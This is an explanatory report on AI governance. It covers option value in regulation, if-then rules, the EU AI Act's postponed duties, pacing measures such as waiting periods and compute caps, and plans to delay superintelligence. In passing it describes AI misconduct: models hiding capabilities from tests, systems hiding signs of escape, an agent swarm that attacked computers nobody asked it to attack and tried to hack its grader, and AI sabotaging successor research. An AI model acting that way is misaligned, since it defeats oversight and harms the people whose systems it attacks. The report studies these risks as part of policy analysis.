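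Preparing to regulate before imposing restrictions has option value, and an example shows when this is worth the risk of waiting. Suppose a rule would cost society 10 and would prevent a harm that has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost 200. Building the capacity to regulate costs 2. If the harm is coming, there is a probability q that a warning arrives early enough for the government to impose the rule and prevent the harm.

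Regulating now costs 10. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, which is 10 per cent of 200. Building capacity and waiting costs 2 for certain. In the one case in ten where the harm is coming, society also pays 10 for the rule if the warning arrives in time and 200 if it doesn't. The expected cost is

2 + 0.1 × [10q + 200(1 − q)] = 22 − 19q

This is below 10 only if q is greater than 12/19, or about 63 per cent. Waiting with capacity is better than doing nothing if q is above about 11 per cent. So over a wide range, from 11 to 63 per cent, waiting with capacity is better than doing nothing but worse than acting at once.

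| Assumption | Chance of a timely warning needed for waiting to beat regulating now |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 63% |
| If the harm is not coming, a false alarm still triggers the rule 20% of the time | 73% |
| A rule written now would prevent the harm only 70% of the time | 32% |
| The harm would cost 2,000 instead of 200 | 96% |
| The harm has a 3% chance instead of 10% | Any |

The table includes cases that fit each side's argument. Winter and Bullock stress that governments are bad at predicting technology, so an early rule may miss its target, as in the third row. They cite, for example, a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Supporters of precaution have in mind the fourth row, where the harm is so great that waiting is safe only if a warning is nearly certain. The last row describes the many small risks that don't justify a rule in advance.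 For these, even the capacity is worth building only if the chance of a timely warning is above 35 per cent.

Nobody has measured q, and it surely differs from one danger to another. AI-assisted fraud leaves victims who complain, so a government will usually hear of it in time to limit the damage. A biological attack might give no warning, although tests could show beforehand that models were becoming able to help with one. Loss of control probably has the lowest q, because a system about to escape human control might hide the signs. These differences are a reason to impose restrictions for different dangers at different times rather than adopt one policy for AI as a whole.

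Governments can also raise q through testing and reporting, which make a warning more likely. In the basic example, each increase of ten percentage points in q is worth 1.9, nearly as much as the capacity costs. But a warning is useful only if the government can respond quickly enough.

### Rules that start at a stated capability

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that takes effect when a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI policy, popularised the term in 2024. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers cannot easily get such help from it.

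An if-then rule is triggered by what a model can do, so it can take effect before anyone is hurt. It places little burden on companies until a model comes close to the threshold. If a legislature has passed the rule in advance, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, nobody has to win a new political argument after the warning. This answers much of the complaint that radical optionality may never lead to action, and Winter and Bullock include if-then rules among their flexible tools. A company's voluntary commitment is less reliable because the company can rewrite it under pressure.

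A rule triggered by a model's dangerous abilities depends on measuring them accurately. Tests can underestimate them, because a model may conceal what it can do or outsiders may find ways to get more out of it after release. Lawmakers can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level they fear, but the rule will then apply more often when it isn't needed. They can also use a cruder measure that is harder to dispute, such as the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers of such models have extra duties to test for dangers and report serious incidents. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, but a compute threshold can miss small models that are dangerous.

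The second half of the commitment can also fail, because the safeguard it requires may not exist. "If a model can do this, then protect it from thieves" is workable because people know how to improve security. But nobody has yet found a method for carrying out "If a model could escape human control, then make it safe." Until somebody does, the rule has to require the developer to stop, and lawmakers should expect companies to resist it as strongly as they would resist a ban.

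### How the EU's early rules have fared

The AI Act is the largest attempt so far to regulate AI before most of its harms are known. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, which include systems that help choose job applicants, assess borrowers or assist the police. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July.

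The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, more than six years after the proposal. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the delay occurred because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

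This supports Winter and Bullock's claim that capacity takes years to build. The podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) covered the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. But the deadline probably also helped create some of that capacity, because standards bodies and national governments would have had less reason to begin without a law on the way.

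The evidence on the cost of the AI Act is thin. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission first estimated a maximum compliance cost of €10,000 per company and later said that several of its estimates might be too low. The Commission expected postponing the Act's duties to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, or about 15 to 45 cents for each person in the EU. These figures cover administration but leave out products that companies might never launch because of the Act, which is its critics' main worry, and any harm that the duties would have prevented during the delay. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the amendment because it considered the changes technical. The scholars Niestadt cites disagree about whether the Act hinders innovation or encourages it by increasing trust.

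Both camps have criticised the EU's delay. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has gained time without correcting the excessive demands on high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the amendment, contained an if-then rule. The high-risk duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. An association of technology companies asked for fixed dates instead, and the final law has them. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties may again take effect before the standards are ready.

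AI also changed while lawmakers were working. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so the Parliament and the governments of the member states added one during the negotiations, once they could see the technology. That chapter has applied since August 2025, on schedule and before most of the rules in the original proposal. It relies heavily on a code of practice under which developers document their safety measures and report to the EU's AI Office, an approach similar to what Winter and Bullock recommend.

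The 2026 amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added the ban because "nudification" apps had spread since the Act was adopted. It covers systems built to make such images, and those that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after lawmakers signed it. They could act quickly because the harm was visible and the rule was narrow, but many people had already become victims. A similar delay would be far more dangerous if the harm could not be stopped once it had begun.

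## How much time do slowdown measures buy, and how can they backfire?

If rules take years to write, governments and companies could slow AI down until the rules are ready. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. No leading developer did so. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a different request, signed in July 2026 by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

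### From a pause to pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) rejects the 2023 request but supports pacing now. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that developers could have done little with extra time in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

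This is a good reason to expect more from alignment research now than in 2023, but governments would have benefited from the time too. The European Union's technical standards for high-risk AI took years to develop and still came late.

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

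His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

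On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to testing by the government or licensed auditors, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing frontier development more generally. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Congress may consider the proposal because Democrats take control in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unreceptive.

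Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that froze the present ranking would benefit the leader. Slowing down could still be right, but this is a reason to prefer limits set by law and checked by outsiders.

### How the measures work

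The simplest measure is to delay training the next model. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the decision. Research continues during the delay, so training will start with any better methods researchers have found by then.

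A waiting period applies to research instead. After finishing a frontier model, a company must wait a set time before using it to improve later models, and use an older model in the meantime. Amodei suggests an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this period could get longer.

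A waiting period slows research more when AI is improving faster, so its effect would be mild in ordinary times and strong if recursive self-improvement takes off. Suppose new models double the speed of research every six months. A company using a 14-day-old model would then work about 5 per cent more slowly than with the newest one. With a 90-day-old model, it would work 29 per cent more slowly. If research speed doubled every month instead, the slowdowns would be 28 and 88 per cent.

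A third option is to cap the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66 per cent of its compute this way and 19 per cent to serve customers. Under a 20 per cent cap, the share serving customers would rise to 51 per cent, and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities would rise from 4 to 11 per cent. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

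Sorting capabilities work from safety work is the difficult part. Larsen and Dean would count any work that helps capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This would close a loophole, but it would also discourage alignment research that happens to make models more useful. Lifland and colleagues instead suggest requiring companies to spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on research whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. Companies would gain little by hiding capabilities work in that research, because rivals could copy it.

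Companies could still cheat. A fuller version of the compute proposal, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), estimates that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap might really be using 21 per cent.

Amodei prefers a fourth measure, an if-then rule that blocks the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold unless their safety and security have improved to match. Unlike a compute cap, this rewards companies for better safeguards, but somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company may cause no more than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. That would add up to 11 per cent over a year, and nobody can measure such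 a risk accurately enough to tell 1 per cent from 3. Lifland and colleagues consider if-then rules the best system in principle but warn that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. No one can say in advance how much delay such a rule would cause, because that depends on whoever judges the safeguards.

The measures can also work together. On the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more effect in the long run. A long waiting period also delays when an AI system can sabotage research on its successor.

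### How much delay would they cause?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much delay several of these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the figures for training and waiting periods, and Larsen and Dean give the figure for the compute cap.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
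|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | Not given separately |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration that recursive self-improvement might cause | Not given separately |

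A six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI by only days because the research behind the model continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American competitors are seldom more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since the delay may hurt Anthropic's business badly while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make the model's weights much harder to steal once they exist.

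The figures for waiting periods depend on companies observing the waits throughout the acceleration. For the 60 to 90-day period, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

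The estimates for waiting periods and delayed training rest on the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. In the simulation, more capable AI speeds up research, which produces still more capable AI. The forecasters estimate a delay by comparing the simulation with and without the measure.

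In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their original method of setting the requirement for automated coding has "huge weaknesses". They based it on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, but nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from it, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5, and after three doublings it would be 4, so engineers would work five times as fast. Uplift is easier to interpret, but measurements of it are rough.

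The forecasts have moved by much more than most of the delays in the table. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that fully automated AI research would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the group's forecasters expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

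An estimated delay can still be accurate if the dates are wrong, because the same error affects the simulation with and without the measure. It is less likely to be accurate if the simulation is wrong about how much AI speeds up research. If the experts who expect broad automation around 2050 are right, a model that is 14 days old will be almost as good as the newest one for many years, so a waiting period will do little good or harm. Lifland describes the published figures as medians of wide distributions, so they are best used to judge which measures are stronger.

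Other research gives mixed support for compute caps. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that halving compute growth would also halve growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. This result depends on the assumption that AI cannot take off through better software alone, but such a takeoff is what most worries supporters of pacing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovations dramatically, because researchers had made many of them with little compute.

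A cap set as a percentage also weakens as a company adds chips. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent leaves a company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. If its stock of chips tripled every year, its research compute would return to the old amount after about 16 months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage.

The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is too short by Amodei's own standard, because he hopes to gain a year or two and it would gain less than half a year. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei claims without argument that careful management can make the risks very small. Amodei responds to calls for a full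 stop by saying it would be "infeasible and undesirable".

How companies use the time may matter more than its length. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. This shift does not delay AI, and in both cases the resulting risk is within a percentage point of that under the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. Gan assumes both the starting risks and the rate at which compute produces safety, but the result challenges plans that would give customers most of the compute freed by a slowdown.

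### What should a limit measure?

Companies that want to limit capability directly need a common way to measure it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to do this (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). His limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase.

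If a model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better predictor that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. An agreement could set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below until its developer has shown that the safeguards are adequate. Perplexity is attractive for this because, unlike ordinary tests, it has no maximum score for models to reach.

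However, perplexity is an incomplete measure of what a model can do, and developers could game it, for example by making a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test while keeping it good at programming.

The limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The training could also make AI more dangerous, because imperfect rewards are a suspected cause of misalignment.

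These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. Lifland and colleagues would combine many tests into one index and keep some of the tests secret to make cheating harder. A limit on compute does not require measuring capability, but it does not account for improvements in efficiency. An agreement could use several measures and apply whichever limit a company reached first, although each extra measure would add false alarms.

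### May competitors agree to slow down?

American competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants between companies is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Rivals do not break antitrust law merely by behaving alike, and they may generally lobby together for new laws, even ones that would reduce competition. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day waiting period are fairly safe legally because one company decided on them alone. A private deal between companies to cap their research would be much riskier, and a good motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

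A law requiring all companies to slow down would avoid the problem, since they wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. Until such a law exists, the government could tell companies which discussions it considers legal.

A company can also stop alone and see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that the company halt its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals carry on. This limits the loss if nobody joins in. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and Irving acknowledges that companies rarely act on such evidence. A promise to stay stopped only if others stop also looks more like an invitation to make a deal than a unilateral pause.

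### How a slowdown can backfire

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence lists many ways a pause could make things worse. It might, for example, come too early, when researchers have little to study, and use up the public's patience before it is needed. Amodei's view of 2023 is an example of this worry. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that an early halt would stop people from learning when the critical period will come. It recommends limits that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

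An early pause could also discredit later warnings, because a pause that ends without a disaster looks like a false alarm even if it prevented the disaster. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode against warnings about AI ever since. The best evidence for this effect comes from weather forecasting, where the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking cover. A worldwide halt that came too soon would damage its supporters' credibility much more than an unnecessary 14-day waiting period, which would be a minor imposition.

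A slowdown may also move AI development to other companies or countries. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The 60- to 90-day waiting period is shorter than that lead, but the compute cap might erase it. However, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The UN panel's figures for the largest known clusters imply a smaller but still large ratio of five to one. China could reduce the gap by pooling its compute or getting around American export controls.

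China would also slow down somewhat if the United States did. Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones, and they may steal methods or weights, so weaker American models would give them less to copy. Lifland and colleagues use this to argue that a domestic slowdown is worthwhile even before any agreement with China. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on such copying, and the argument weakens as Chinese companies approach the frontier.

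If a government restricted only private companies, the most dangerous work might move into secret military projects, where outside evaluators could not see it. There is little direct evidence on whether this would happen with AI, but when biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, the Soviet biological weapons programme carried on. A law that applied the same limits to government projects could reduce the danger, but enforcing it against an army would be much harder than auditing a company.

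Another danger is an overhang, in which unused compute builds up during a slowdown and allows very fast progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says this happens only if the restrictions end suddenly or somebody evades them. Progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded more than 50 bombs within about two months, including the most powerful ever tested.

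A compute cap is especially prone to this problem because the chips stay in the company's data centres. If a government abruptly lifted a 15 per cent cap, a company could return to 66 per cent and more than quadruple its research compute, even if it had bought no chips in the meantime. Ending a 14-day waiting period, by contrast, would only give researchers a model two weeks newer. A government can avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually, but not if the cap ends suddenly because a court strikes it down or another country breaks an agreement.

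A temporary halt might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which a pause would probably destroy for a long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of never restarting is low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again.

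Biologists who paused their genetic experiments resumed most of them within a year, but no country approved Golden Rice for farming until more than two decades after the first prototype. The biologists were eager to restart, while many of the children who needed Golden Rice had no influence over the regulators. AI looks more like the biologists' case, because rich companies and over a billion users would press for an end to any halt. Investors would have less reason to leave under a compute cap than under a halt, because companies could sell more of their compute to customers. Legislators could guard against a limit persisting by default by giving it an expiry date and requiring a new vote to extend it, but companies would then have a reason to wait it out.

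## What do the most detailed plans to delay superintelligence propose?

The speed limits now under discussion for American companies would probably delay superintelligence by months, or by about a year under a strict cap on research compute. Two groups have worked out how governments could delay it for a decade or more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

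Both plans start with a deal between the two countries and depend on controlling AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few factories make them. They differ on how to use the extra time. The AI Futures Project would keep making AI more capable under supervision, up to the level of the best human experts, so that it can help with safety research. Scher and colleagues would stop well before that level.

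### Plan A, stage by stage

*AI 2040* describes several options for an American president in 2029 and recommends one, Plan A. It is not a forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart the United States when doing so benefits them.

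*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their chips, starting with any company that has bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, for about $100 million. All new training pauses, but people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

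Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. The first is to gain time. The members set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together as they grow confident that the next step is safe.

The second principle is "total research transparency", under which companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot a dangerous shortcut or an attempt to make a model secretly loyal to its maker.

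Publication also lets rivals catch up, which serves the third principle, spreading AI widely. Dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. The United States gets 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, and China gets 20 per cent. The other 45 per cent goes to the rest of the world, mostly to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories.

The last principle is reversibility. The Consortium holds back new algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, roughly 200 times as many as when the deal began. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them, to keep these chips out of a renewed race. If the deal collapsed,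 each owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. Because nobody assumes that these systems are fully aligned, companies keep them in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. Meanwhile, billions of copies of the systems work on alignment.

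Regulators begin to loosen the limits in 2040, and people hand over institutions and equipment until they can no longer shut the AI systems down. This last step is irreversible, although the plan promises reversibility. In Alexander's account, human leaders would still make everyday policy, but aligned AI would control the nuclear weapons. The 2040 date is flexible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six people who wrote the plan, notes that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

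### Growth and employment under Plan A

Even this slowdown would bring faster change than any country has known. The American economy would grow by about 50 per cent in 2032, a pace that would double it in under two years. At its usual rate of around 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years. Governments would limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the permits.

AI systems and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by value in 2032 and 85 per cent in 2035. Hamamoto reports that the American employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038, while 80,000 Hours puts it at 8 per cent by 2036–37. The government charges for permits to use compute and robots, and pays most of the money to citizens. Each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the AI Futures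 Project calls "a concession to political reality".

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, seriously doubts that the economy could grow by 50 per cent in a single year. The AI Futures Project replies that it is unsure of the figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy. The safety argument doesn't depend on such fast growth, but public support for the deal might. The dividend supports people who lose their jobs while the deal is in force, and voters might turn against the deal if machines replaced workers faster than they enriched the country.

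### How Plan A compares with the alternatives

Eli Lifland, another of the six, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The table gives his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. The last column shows the range of odds that five team members gave of each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
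|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and he helped write the plan that ranks best. He attributes the gap to the amount of safety research, estimating that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years, compared with only 200 in a race.

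The team members agree much more about Plan A than about the race. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A, but from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt) under the race. Plan A therefore raises that chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. Even 26 points would be a huge gain, but the plan's side effects, such as a war over a broken deal, could more easily outweigh it.

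In August, Lifland and colleagues reconsidered the order of the steps in their plan. They now think the United States might do better to start with domestic limits, perhaps a temporary ban on improving frontier models while officials prepare more detailed rules, and then extend them to other countries. The plan would then depend less on a sudden diplomatic breakthrough.

### A treaty to halt progress

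Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They would therefore stop AI development before AI can automate AI research.

Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the treaty would ban repeating that training. People could keep using existing models.

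Other provisions would require governments to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, together they would perform 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Small unapproved training runs would therefore still be possible, but large ones would be very slow.

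The most controversial provisions restrict research. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 within two and a half years, and after ten years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes almost 60,000 times as many today. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone saved about two years of ordinary progress. Without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

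The plans would ban only research that advances general AI or helps people evade the monitoring, and would explicitly exempt safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list. The boundary between banned and permitted research would be hard to draw, because a technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. Scher and colleagues admit that the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

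The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The Council could admit other powerful countries, but it would stay small to change the rules quickly. Members would pressure countries outside the treaty, first with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, they could disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

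Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of the treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adds restrictions as political support grows. They acknowledge that support for the full treaty does not yet exist.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | All new training at first, then any AI above a rising ceiling | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and research towards superintelligence |
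| What continues | Use of existing models, public research, and growth in compute | Use of existing models, smaller training runs, and specialised AI |
| Who decides | National regulators who can see one another's companies, with a ceiling that the members raise jointly | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| How long | From 2029 to 2040 in the story, or longer if alignment is unsolved | As long as necessary, potentially decades |
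| What ends it | Enough confidence in alignment to resume scaling gradually | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus on methods, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up more of AI's benefits than Plan A. In Bostrom's model, waiting decades makes sense mainly for people who also give weight to future generations or who think the initial risk is high.

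### Would a halt collapse into a faster race?

*AI 2040* includes a shutdown, Plan S, that closely resembles the treaty. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it "might be better than Plan A". According to Hamamoto, the project's main objection is that even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Companies would then resume the race, and alignment researchers would have spent the shutdown studying weak models.

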